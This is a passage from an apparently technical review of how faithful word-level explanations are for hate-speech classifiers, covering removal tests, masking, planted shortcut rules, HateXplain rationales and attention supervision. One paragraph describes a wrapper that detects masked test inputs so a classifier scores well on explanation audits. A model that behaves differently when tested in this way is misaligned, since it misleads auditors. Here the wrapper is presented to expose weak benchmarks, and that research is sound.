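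Deleting the words that SHAP chose lowered F1 by 39 points for the random forest and 37 for XGBoost. Deleting LIME's words lowered it by 28 points for both. The drop was 25 and 27 points for the human rationales, which are the words annotators had marked, and 19 and 18 for random words. Each figure is the largest drop among several rules for choosing how many words to delete. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are more faithful than the human rationales.

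For the random forest, SHAP's lead is hard to interpret. SHAP selected about 12 words per comment on average, while LIME and the random choice selected about 4, and the average comment is only 12 to 15 words long. The researchers counted a comment with no words left as not offensive, so an explanation that named every word of every comment would have reduced the classifier to chance and looked very faithful. The result for XGBoost is more convincing because SHAP and the random choice both selected about 4 words on average, although SHAP's 37 points came from a low threshold that selects many words. SHAP's words for XGBoost also overlapped less with the annotators' words than randomly chosen words did. If the test is right, the classifier relied heavily on words that no annotator would have highlighted.

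F1 is also a problem because it compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones, so an explanation scores better when deleting the words it names makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags "I love [IDENTITY]" because of the identity term. A faithful explanation names that term, but deleting it corrects the label and raises F1, which counts against the explanation. Comprehensiveness avoids this because it tracks the class the classifier originally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

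Carvalho and colleagues also asked the language models LLaMa 3 and Gemma 3 to classify the comments and name the decisive words. Deleting those words lowered F1 by 20 to 23 points, which they take as a sign that such explanations are less faithful. But when asked for single words, LLaMa 3 named only about 2.5 per comment, and the study compares explanations of different classifiers. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same classifier and delete the same number of words.

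### Masked posts are unlike real ones

Removing "hate" from "I hate [IDENTITY]" leaves "I [IDENTITY]", which hardly anyone would post. Masked texts like this are usually out of distribution, meaning they differ from anything in the training data. A common worry is that the classifier's score falls because the text is broken rather than because an important word is gone.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too simple. For one trained classifier, the change in words must have caused the fall, because the tester changed nothing else. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from data to treat as evidence, but if the classifier never saw a mask symbol in training, its response to one depends largely on accidents such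 as the random numbers used to start training.

Their example is a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol, which has no rating in the training data. Each word's importance score is the difference between the model's rating of the word and its rating of that symbol. Two models that rate all the real words identically could therefore give quite different explanations if they rate the symbol differently.

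A classifier can also behave differently on real posts than on the test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to distinguish between original texts, rationales on their own and texts with the rationale removed, and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapped system returned the classifier's normal output for original texts. It assigned no confidence to the predicted class when the rationale was removed, and full confidence when given the rationale alone.

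On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for the real reviews. With the wrapper, rationales made of random words reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. A company could use the wrapper to pass an audit. Even if nobody cheats, the result shows that useless explanations can score well on these tests, because the scores depend on texts that the classifier never has to handle in use.

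### Infilling, retraining and training on masks

One way to handle the gaps left by removed words is infilling, which replaces them with likely words, as Jin and colleagues and Balkır and colleagues do when they score identity terms. Hase and colleagues compared infilling with four other ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how much accuracy the models lost. Replacing tokens with the mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Infilling often reduced it by more than ten points more than the better of these two methods.

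A larger loss of accuracy is taken as a sign that the texts are less familiar to the model. This inference is doubtful for infilling, where an infilling model supplies replacement words. If "hate" is replaced with "love" in "I hate [IDENTITY]", the new sentence is normal and a good classifier should change its answer. The test would count that correct change as an error because it keeps the original label. Infilling thus produces more natural texts than the comparison suggests, although its results still depend on the infilling model.

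Another reply is to remove the supposedly important words from all the training and test texts, retrain the classifier and see how much accuracy it loses. Texts with gaps then resemble the ones the new classifier was trained on. But Hsia and colleagues object that the new classifier is not the one that needed explaining. If abusive posts often contain two insults, a retrained model can rely on the second once the first is gone, even if the original model never used the second. The method then measures how much information remains in the data. It also evaluates a whole collection of explanations at once, so it can't test the explanation of a single flagged post.

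EVAL-X leaves the original classifier unchanged and scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. This model may rely on different words than the classifier does. Hsia and colleagues also found that EVAL-X gives the best possible scores to rationales that merely encode the answer. For example, an explainer could highlight a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The punctuation would reveal the label to the separate model without being the reason for the classifier's prediction.

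The most direct solution is to train the classifier itself to accept masked text. Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance from a similar procedure, although training could take about twice as long, or somewhat more, and was unstable on two tasks. When all the words were masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, but the models trained on masked text did not.

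Training models on masks had a large effect on the tests. On the sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each input and kept the one with the best sufficiency, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only the rationale. The average drop was 15.4 percentage points for models trained on masks and −1.5 points for ordinary models, which were slightly more confident with these fragments than with the full text. Fragments that push an ordinary model to an extreme answer are easy to find, and this probably explains some of the good scores in earlier studies.

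Training a toxicity classifier on masked text, however, changes what its scores on masked text mean. Most HateXplain sentences with a neutral identity term are labeled hate speech. If training masks everything except that term and keeps the label, the classifier learns that an identity term surrounded by gaps probably comes from a hateful post, which is a sensible guess about the missing words. An auditor who masks "hate" in "I hate [IDENTITY]" would then see a high score and might conclude that the classifier flags any mention of the group. Yet the same classifier could give a low score to "I live with two [IDENTITY]", where nothing is missing. Testing how it treats a mere mention of the group requires a complete sentence.

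### Planting a rule and looking for it

All these tests lack a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by teaching a classifier a rule and checking whether explanations found the words in it. They used film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments (9% of the comments were toxic). They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens that occurred nowhere else, and labelled the copies according to the rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.

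Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. With a single-token rule, one invented token means "toxic" and another means "not toxic". With a token-in-context rule, these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. With an ordered-pair rule, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the last two, they also put single tokens from the rule into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier had to learn the combination.

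They then tested whether the models had learned the rule, using new texts that all contained the planted tokens. The BERT models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right half of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the planted tokens decided the BERT models' predictions, so a faithful ranking of tokens by importance should put them at the top.

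The table gives results for BERT on the Wikipedia comments. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranked tokens that were planted. The last column gives the average number of top-ranked tokens needed to include both tokens of the token-in-context rule, and the best possible score is 2.

| Method | Precision, single token | Precision, token in context | Precision, ordered pair | Depth, token in context |
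|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 88 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 65 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 77 |

LIME found the single tokens every time but often missed one of two tokens that worked together. An additive fit to a rule that needs both words should give them equal weight, so LIME's inability to represent interactions doesn't fully explain this failure. A shortage of masked copies doesn't explain it either, since 100 copies already gave a precision of 0.54. The cause is unclear, but testing only single words would not have revealed the problem.

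The methods in the first two rows use the same gradient, which has one entry for each dimension of a token's vector. Taking the gradient's length makes every entry count, while taking the mean lets positive and negative entries cancel out. The length gives an almost perfect method and the mean a poor one, yet many studies mention this choice only in passing. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the symbol for unknown words than with the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the unknown-word symbol appears in BERT's training for the task and the mask symbol does not.

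The ranking of methods changes with the classifier. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence, the length of the gradient had a precision of only 0.37 for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros reached at least 0.95 for all three rules. An auditor choosing a method would have to repeat the experiment with the type of model being audited.

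Even the best method recovers only the words in the rule, not the rule itself. The length of a gradient is never negative, so it can't show which label a token favours. With the ordered-pair rule, the two tokens rank highest in either order, although reversing them reverses the label. With the token-in-context rule, the ranking doesn't show that both tokens had to be present. Planted rules are also more clear-cut than anything a classifier learns about "hate" and identity terms, which occur in many other roles and only sometimes decide the label. Finally, each result comes from a single training run.

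### Predicting the score under any mask

Another test treats the explanation as a prediction. It masks random sets of words, uses the explanation to predict the classifier's score each time, and compares the predictions with the real scores. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, call the result faithfulness and measure it as

*R*² = 1 − Σ [ *f*(*S*) − *g*(*S*) ]² / Σ [ *f*(*S*) − *f̄* ]²,

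where *f*(*S*) is the classifier's score when only the words in *S* are visible, *g*(*S*) is the explanation's prediction and *f̄* is the average score. They use 10,000 random masks for each text. A perfect explanation gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0.

Unlike comprehensiveness, this measure can distinguish a classifier that needs both words from one for which either is enough. Let *x* and *y* be 1 when the first and second word are visible and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score is 0.9*xy* if both words are needed and 0.9*x* + 0.9*y* − 0.9*xy* if either is enough. Each formula gets an *R*² of 1 for its own classifier. Applying the first formula to the second classifier gives errors of 0.9 on two of the four masks and an *R*² of −1.67. A rationale that only listed the two words would score perfectly on comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency for both classifiers.

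The measure also shows how much an additive explanation leaves out. The best additive fit gives both words a weight of 0.45 for either classifier and has an *R*² of 0.67. If a classifier gives a high score only when three words are all present, the best *R*² falls to 0.43, and with five words, as in "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", it falls to 0.16. This shortfall shows that words interact but doesn't identify the interaction. Finding it requires adding terms for groups of words and checking which terms improve the prediction. Kang and colleagues do this with reviews such as "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the two form a double negative.

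A low *R*² isn't evidence that Shapley values are wrong, because they aren't designed to predict the classifier's scores on masked text. A rationale without numbers can't be tested this way until someone decides what scores it implies.

An explanation can have a high *R*² and still miss an interaction that decides the label, as the additive fit to classifier A did, and larger combinations are easier to miss. If each word stays visible half of the time, a given pair is complete in a quarter of the masks, but a given group of five words is complete in only one of 32. A five-word combination that adds 1 to the score therefore causes about an eighth as much variance as a single word that adds 1. Most of the 10,000 masks also remove about half of the text, so *R*² reflects how well the explanation fits the classifier's behaviour on fragments much more than on the post and small edits to it. A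 separate test on masks that remove only a few words would show whether the explanation also holds when the post is nearly intact.

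## HateXplain and training on human rationales

Removal tests are used to evaluate explanations of a finished classifier. Another approach is to train the classifier to rely on the words that people would highlight. If that worked, an explanation that looked right to a moderator would also be faithful. The main attempts have used HateXplain, the first hate-speech dataset in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels.

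### Posts, labels and highlights

Mathew and colleagues merged the word lists of three earlier studies and used them to collect 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, 20,148 in total. They left out posts with links, pictures or videos, since annotators might not have been able to see that material. After a trial with 621 crowd workers, they kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted, and the majority decided. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though Mathew and colleagues note that other hate-speech datasets had much lower values.

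If the majority labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post on average, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 tokens. The workers who highlighted a post had not always labelled it, so some highlights are one person's justification of other people's decision. Normal posts have no highlights.

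Searching with word lists favours explicit language. A post like "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" can enter the dataset only if it contains a listed word. The three most common content words in the hate-speech highlights, two slurs and "moslems", occur in 30% of all hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three occur in 47%. A method that only highlighted slurs would therefore often agree with the annotators. If the classifier also relied on slurs, the same highlights would do well on removal tests, but these results wouldn't show whether the classifier can combine words.

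The lists also brought in 7,814 posts that annotators labeled normal, so a classifier can't succeed just by looking for listed words. But because Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts and Twitter 74% of the normal ones, a classifier could gain accuracy by learning each site's typical vocabulary, which no annotator would highlight as hateful.

### From highlights to an attention target

To train a classifier on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues turned them into target values for its attention weights. Let *r*ᵢ be the share of annotators who highlighted token *i*. The target for that token is

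*t*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ/τ),

where a smaller τ concentrates the target on the highlighted tokens. Suppose all three annotators highlight "hate" in "I hate [IDENTITY]", two of them highlight the identity term, and nobody highlights "I". With τ = 1, the targets for the three words are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.34. With τ = 0.2, they are 0.01, 0.84 and 0.16. In a normal post, every token gets the same target.

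Training then reduces the usual error on the labels plus a penalty for attention that differs from the target:

*L* = *L*(label) − λ Σ *t*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the attention weight of token *i*. In BERT, these are the weights that the classification token gives to the other tokens in the last layer.

The training target records which words matter but not how they relate. Annotators might highlight two insults because either one makes a post offensive, or highlight "hate" and an identity term because the sentence is hateful only with both. In each case, the target would only mark two words as important. In "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter", highlights on "not" and "matter" don't show that one word reverses the other. Averaging the annotators' highlights loses more information. If one annotator marks an insult and the group it is aimed at, while another marks a different insult and group,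 the average doesn't show which words belonged together.

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) also point out in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* that if annotators highlight every word of "I hate [IDENTITY]", each word gets a target of one third, the same target as each word of a normal post such as "I love [IDENTITY]". They observe that annotators tend to highlight the whole sentence when a post is hateful but contains no aggressive expression. The training signal is therefore weakest for the posts whose meaning depends most on combinations of words.

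### The results of 2021

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and a BiRNN, an older network that reads a text in both directions, with and without the highlights. They explained each classifier with its attention weights and with LIME. Three of the measures in the table concern plausibility. Token F1 combines precision and recall for the selected tokens. IOU F1 counts a match only if more than half of the tokens selected by either the explanation or the annotators were selected by both. AUPRC measures how well the explanation's scores rank highlighted tokens above the others, without a cut-off. For comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency, the rationale was the five highest-scoring tokens.

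| Classifier and explanation | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Rationale sufficiency (lower is better) | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, attention | 0.621 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| BiRNN, LIME | 0.621 | 0.308 | −0.075 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
| BiRNN with highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
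| BiRNN with highlights, LIME | 0.629 | 0.343 | −0.075 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 |
| BERT with highlights, attention | 0.698 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| BERT with highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 |

Training on highlights raised accuracy by less than one point for both networks. In the BiRNN, attention matched the annotators much better, with AUPRC rising from 0.643 to 0.841, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and rationale sufficiency became slightly worse. In BERT, attention matched the annotators less well after training, although the training was meant to align them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the uniform targets of heavily highlighted posts. That may be part of the reason, but the BiRNN had the same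 targets and its match with the annotators improved.

The LIME rows provide an independent check because LIME doesn't use attention. If the BiRNN had begun to rely more on the words annotators marked, LIME's explanations should have moved towards those words too. They moved only slightly, with AUPRC rising by 0.035 for LIME compared with 0.198 for attention. For BERT, AUPRC fell for both. The BiRNN's gain therefore seems to come mostly from changes in its attention weights, and much less from changes in which words determine its labels.

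BERT with highlights was the most accurate classifier, yet its attention had the worst rationale sufficiency in the study. One reason is that a classifier can gain accuracy by using any word that predicts the label, whether or not an annotator would mark it. Mathew and colleagues also chose λ for the best classification, not the best explanations. In addition, BERT has mixed the words together by the last layer, so a large weight at the position of "hate" may draw on information about the identity term. A test that keeps only "hate" removes that information. When LIME explained the same classifier, comprehensiveness was the best in the study, at 0.500, and rationale sufficiency was close to zero. Attention was therefore a poor way to explain this classifier, which was not especially hard to explain.

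The best rationale sufficiency was −0.082, for LIME explanations of a third network with an accuracy of 0.627. The negative score means the classifier was more confident with only the five selected words than with the whole post, which happens when the rest of the post counts against the label. Suppose a classifier scores "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room" at 0.60 and the slur alone at 0.95. If the rationale is the slur, rationale sufficiency is −0.35. This counts as better than zero, although the explanation leaves out the words that lowered the classifier's score.

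### Predicting the highlights

Kim and colleagues avoid uniform targets by not training attention directly. In the first stage of their method, Masked Rationale Prediction, BERT receives a post with the highlight labels for about half its tokens and has to predict the other labels. For example, given "I hate [IDENTITY]" and a label showing that annotators highlighted "hate", BERT might have to predict whether they also highlighted the identity term. In the second stage, they train the same network to classify posts without highlights.

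The first stage makes the network evaluate each word in the context of its neighbours, which is closer to learning combinations of words than matching a separate number for each word. But the explanations changed little. Compared with ordinary BERT, the token F1 of attention rose from 0.497 to 0.504 and comprehensiveness from 0.447 to 0.479, while AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.745 and rationale sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.067.

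The effect on bias was larger. One measure of bias is how reliably the classifier scores toxic posts that don't mention a group above harmless posts that do. Combined over ten groups, this measure rose from 0.709 to 0.748. When Kim and colleagues gave BERT extra training on the same posts without the highlights, the score fell to 0.677, so the highlights probably helped the classifier to stop treating a mention of a group as toxic. However, a version that had to predict every highlight, with no labels for neighbouring words, reached 0.746, so the improvement can't be due mainly to seeing how annotators had treated nearby words.

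### Supervising one attention head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, returned to attention but supervised only one of BERT's 144 sets of weights, or heads. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. The method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), reduces

*L* = *L*(label) + α × (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²,

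where *n* is the number of tokens and *r*ᵢ is now 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted token *i* and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to hateful and offensive posts. After training, the weights of the supervised head serve as the explanation.

Attention weights add up to 1, so the penalty is smallest when the head splits all its weight equally among the highlighted tokens. If annotators marked "hate" and the identity term in "I hate [IDENTITY]", the ideal weight is 0.5 for each. These ideal weights are the same whether the classifier needs both words or adds up their separate effects.

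SRA does make attention match the annotators' rationales. Without the penalty (α = 0), the chosen head had an IOU F1 of 0.019. With α = 10, it had 0.537, while the classifier's F1 rose only from 0.671 to 0.683. The choice of head within the layer hardly mattered, since each one reached between 0.528 and 0.551 when trained this way.

Eilertsen and colleagues illustrate the change with "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Without supervision, the head gave the most weight to "you", "go" and "back"; with supervision, it gave 84% of its attention to "hate" and "all". They consider this progress because annotators had treated those two words as decisive. But the hostile part of the sentence is "Go back to where you came from", and "don't" negates "hate", so a moderator who saw only the two highlighted words would misunderstand the post.

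In another example, SRA correctly labelled a friendly "That's my [SLUR] right there!" as normal, with 99% of the attention on the slur. The slur can't be a sufficient reason for that label, because it would count towards the opposite one. The words that make the sentence friendly, such as "my", got almost no weight. Attention weights can't show that one word counted against a label and another outweighed it.

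In a third, more encouraging example, a post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and highlighted words from both halves of the comparison. Ordinary BERT gave "hate speech" a probability of 7%, and SRA gave it 39%. Supervision may have helped the classifier connect the refugees with the foxes, although two training runs can differ on a single post for other reasons. SRA still chose "offensive", with a probability of 60%. Its attention was on the words annotators had highlighted as reasons for the hate-speech label, so a reader could easily take the explanation as support for a label the annotators had rejected.

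### When annotators highlight different words

All these methods combine several annotators' highlights into one target. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues tested targets that preserve the annotators' disagreement. They compared hard rationales, which contain only the tokens that a majority marked, with soft rationales, in which each token's value is the share of annotators who marked it. They also trained on soft labels, such as two thirds "hate" and one third "offensive".

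Their second dataset was HateBRXplain, which contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled the comments as offensive or not and highlighted their rationales. *X-MuTeST* has since added word-level rationales for Hindi and Telugu. Agreement on the highlights (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.62 in HateBRXplain and 0.49 in HateXplain. On average, two HateXplain annotators both marked only 35% of the tokens that either had marked, so a typical annotator's highlights would often fall below the 50% threshold of IOU F1 when compared with another's.

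Some of this disagreement arises because annotators read the same post differently. One HateXplain post calls people who support "illegal immigration" and "islamic culture refugees" idiots, liberals and globalists. Two annotators chose "hate speech" and highlighted words such as "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic", but not "idiot". The third chose "offensive" and highlighted "idiot". The first two apparently saw an attack on immigrants and Muslims, while the third may have seen an insult to their supporters. A model trained on soft rationales highlighted words from both readings and predicted "offensive". Muscato and colleagues take this as evidence that soft training captures diverse views. But the combined highlights don't show which words supported which label, so they may not represent any annotator's reasoning.

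The table shows part of their results. MRP stands for Masked Rationale Prediction.

| Dataset and training | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Rationale sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, HateXplain baseline | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| English, MRP, hard | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| English, SRA, hard | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| English, SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
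| Portuguese, MRP, hard | 0.447 | 0.607 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Portuguese, SRA, hard | 0.716 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Portuguese, SRA, soft | 0.429 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally give better results. That holds for some measures, such as AUPRC in English, but in Portuguese the hard version of SRA was better on all four measures in the table. They used one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. They also describe the negative correlation between comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency as a trade-off, but lower is better for rationale sufficiency, so models that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other.

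They also asked five people to rate 40 explanations from the soft version of SRA for plausibility and faithfulness. To judge faithfulness, the raters had to guess whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words, without seeing how the classifier actually responded. Their ratings therefore measure how convincing the explanations were. The raters disagreed strongly about a post that contains no slur but said girls were joining the Boy Scouts so they could "bring them sandwiches like real women". The model had highlighted words including "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", and the raters scored this explanation's plausibility from 1 to 4 out of 5.

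### What the jump from 0.120 to 0.539 means

Compared with the HateXplain baseline, SRA raises overlap with human rationales from 0.120 to 0.539. Comprehensiveness barely changes, from 0.424 to 0.417, and rationale sufficiency improves from 0.160 to −0.013 (lower is better). On these figures, the explanations became far more plausible and improved on one of the two faithfulness measures, but both improvements are smaller than they appear.

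IOU F1 depends heavily on how many tokens an explanation selects. If the annotators marked five tokens, an explanation that selects three of them and nothing else has an overlap of 3/5 and counts as a match. If it also selects two other tokens, the overlap falls to 3/7 and it no longer counts. AUPRC avoids this problem, and by that measure SRA's lead over the baseline is much smaller, 0.753 against 0.626. Ordinary BERT, which had never been trained on highlights, scored 0.778 in 2021, so its attention ranked the annotators' words slightly better than SRA's does.

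The baseline's rationale sufficiency was also unusually poor. Ordinary BERT's attention scored 0.057, so SRA improves on a classifier without rationale training by about 0.07, compared with 0.17 over the baseline. Ordinary BERT's comprehensiveness was 0.447, slightly better than SRA's.

The figures also do not come from one controlled experiment. On these measures, the baseline and SRA scores in Muscato and colleagues' table are identical to those in the original papers, which used different set-ups. Mathew and colleagues read attention from the last layer, while Eilertsen and colleagues read it from a single head in an earlier one. Even their BERT models without supervision differed, scoring 0.762 and 0.717 respectively on one measure of bias. The most useful comparison would be the comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency of the same head with and without supervision, but Eilertsen and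 colleagues report neither score for the unsupervised head.

### Does matching people make attention faithful?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often did not match gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that artificially constructed weights prove little unless a model could have learned them in training, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. Muscato and colleagues use attention throughout but accept that it may not reflect a model's reasoning.

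Different attention weights can give the same prediction. By the middle layers, the vectors for "hate" and the identity term contain information about each other, so moving attention from one to the other may hardly change the head's output. The classifier would then give the same label, but the explanation would highlight a different word. In BERT, the other heads can also carry the information that decides the label, so a supervised head could match the annotators perfectly while contributing almost nothing to the prediction.

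SRA's results fit this sceptical view. Training can make any head in the layer match the annotators while leaving the classifier about as accurate as before. The model learned these weights in training, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to constructed weights doesn't apply. Still, similar accuracy doesn't prove the classifier works the same way. It may label individual posts differently, or reach the same labels by relying on different words.

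The case for SRA is that the supervised head is part of the classifier. The head's output feeds into later layers, and the penalty adjusts parameters that the classifier uses for its predictions, so training could make the classifier rely more on the words annotators marked. Removing the words that SRA highlights lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.417 on average, so those words affect its predictions. A moderator who only wants to know which words mattered may not care whether their influence passed through that head.

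But SRA's comprehensiveness score on HateXplain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. People tend to highlight the slurs that classifiers rely on, so a fixed list of slurs might also score well without any access to the classifier's workings. A fair test would compare SRA with such a list. On the Portuguese comments, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, while LIME and SHAP scored 0.909 and 0.846 for an ordinary classifier based on the same pre-trained model. The classifiers differed and the explanations may have selected different numbers of words, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether reading an explanation from inside a model makes it more faithful.

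Muscato and colleagues' results offer weak evidence on whether the head matters. They trained one version of SRA on "randomly sampled" tokens instead of the majority's. In English, accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.659, which suggests that training the head to attend to other tokens harmed the classifier. In Portuguese, accuracy stayed at 0.904. However, the English version also had the highest IOU F1 of all, 0.557, which would be very strange if the tokens had been sampled from the whole post. They may have been sampled from the annotators' highlights, in which case the experiment is little help in judging whether the head matters.

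In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) propose a cleaner way to train on rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg had objected that pursuing plausibility can produce explanations that convince people without being true. Resck and colleagues agree that one shouldn't train the explanation, so they train the classifier to give a higher score to the words annotators highlighted in a post than to random words from it. They then explain the trained classifier with LIME or SHAP, which the training doesn't alter. If those explanations match the annotators' words more closely than before, the classifier's behaviour has probably changed.

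The change was small. On HateXplain without the offensive class, a compact version of BERT lost 0.8 points of accuracy, and the AUPRC of its LIME explanations rose by 1.1 points. Rationale sufficiency improved by 0.25, while comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. The large gain in sufficiency comes partly from the method, because the classifier was trained on isolated highlights and the test also uses isolated words. Resck and colleagues trained only the last layer, so training the whole network might achieve more. But their result suggests that making a classifier rely on different words is much harder than training one of its heads to identify them.

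Some papers obscure this difference by counting agreement with people as faithfulness. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) applies SRA's method to Portuguese comments in which experts highlighted words that express moral judgements, such as accusations of betrayal or unfairness. It describes gains of 7.4 points in IOU F1 and 5.0 points in token F1 as a substantial improvement in faithfulness, but both measures only compare the model's highlights with the experts'. The evidence about the classifier itself is a 2.3-point improvement in rationale sufficiency.

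## Explanations that score groups of words

Human rationales and supervised attention heads mark words one at a time, so neither can show that "hate" and an identity term matter only together. Other methods score groups of words. In the earlier invented example, classifier A needs both words to flag "I hate [IDENTITY]", while classifier B adds up their separate effects. For A, such a method could give 0.2 for "hate", 0.1 for the identity term and an extra 0.6 for the pair. For B, it would give 0.5, 0.4 and 0. These numbers reproduce each classifier's score whichever words are masked, unlike the Shapley values, which are the same for both classifiers.

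The difficulty is that a post contains so many groups. The average HateXplain post has about 23 tokens, and the methods differ mainly in which groups they consider:

| Groups that get a score | Number in a 23-token post | A combination that the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| single tokens | 23 | "hate" with [IDENTITY] |
| runs of two or three neighbouring tokens | 43 | an insult in one sentence and its target in the next |
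| phrases of a parse tree | at most 22 | the same insult and target, apart from the rest of the post |
| pairs | 253 | [IDENTITY], "not" and "matter" in "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" |
| triples | 1,771 | combinations of four or more words |
| all groups | about 8.4 million | none |

Calculating the interaction of every possible group exactly requires the classifier to score all 8.4 million masked versions of the post. At 1,000 versions per second, that would take more than two hours.

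### Runs of neighbouring words

The simplest approach considers only words that stand next to each other. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, run the classifier on every run of one, two or three neighbouring words by itself. For each run *g* in a text *S*, they calculate

*d*(*g*) = | *f*(*S*) − *f*(*g*) |,

where *f* is the classifier's output. To score a word, they average *d* over the runs of each length that contain it and add the three averages with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

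This formula can rank an irrelevant word first. In classifier A, "hate [IDENTITY]" scores 0.9 by itself, the same as the full sentence, so *d* is zero for the pair that explains the flag. The final scores are 0.66 for "I", 0.46 for "hate" and 0.40 for the identity term. Rehman and colleagues' results suggest that their software may do something else, such as removing each run from the text. Their explanations had higher comprehensiveness than LIME's in 10 of 12 comparisons on the same classifier, which would be unlikely if the method favoured irrelevant words. The improvements were all smaller than 0.05.

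Even with a better formula, the method would lose the combinations in its last step, which averages the scores of the runs into one number per word. Users therefore never see a score for "hate [IDENTITY]". The three-word limit also excludes many combinations. In "Of course they are stupid. They are just [IDENTITY] after all", the shortest run that contains both the insult and its target has five words.

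Rehman and colleagues then add the words that the language model Llama 3.1 generates when prompted for a rationale. This brings the highlights closer to those of annotators in Hindi, Telugu and English. But the added words come from a different model, so they explain the classifier only if both models rely on the same words.

### Phrases in a parse tree

A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases according to its grammar. In "I hate [IDENTITY]", the words "hate [IDENTITY]" form a phrase, which joins with "I" to form the sentence. Hierarchical methods score each phrase in such a tree or build their own tree. Sampling and Occlusion can also score phrases this way. Some of the earliest hierarchical methods worked only on older kinds of network. HEDGE, a later method designed for text classifiers, builds its hierarchy from Shapley interactions.

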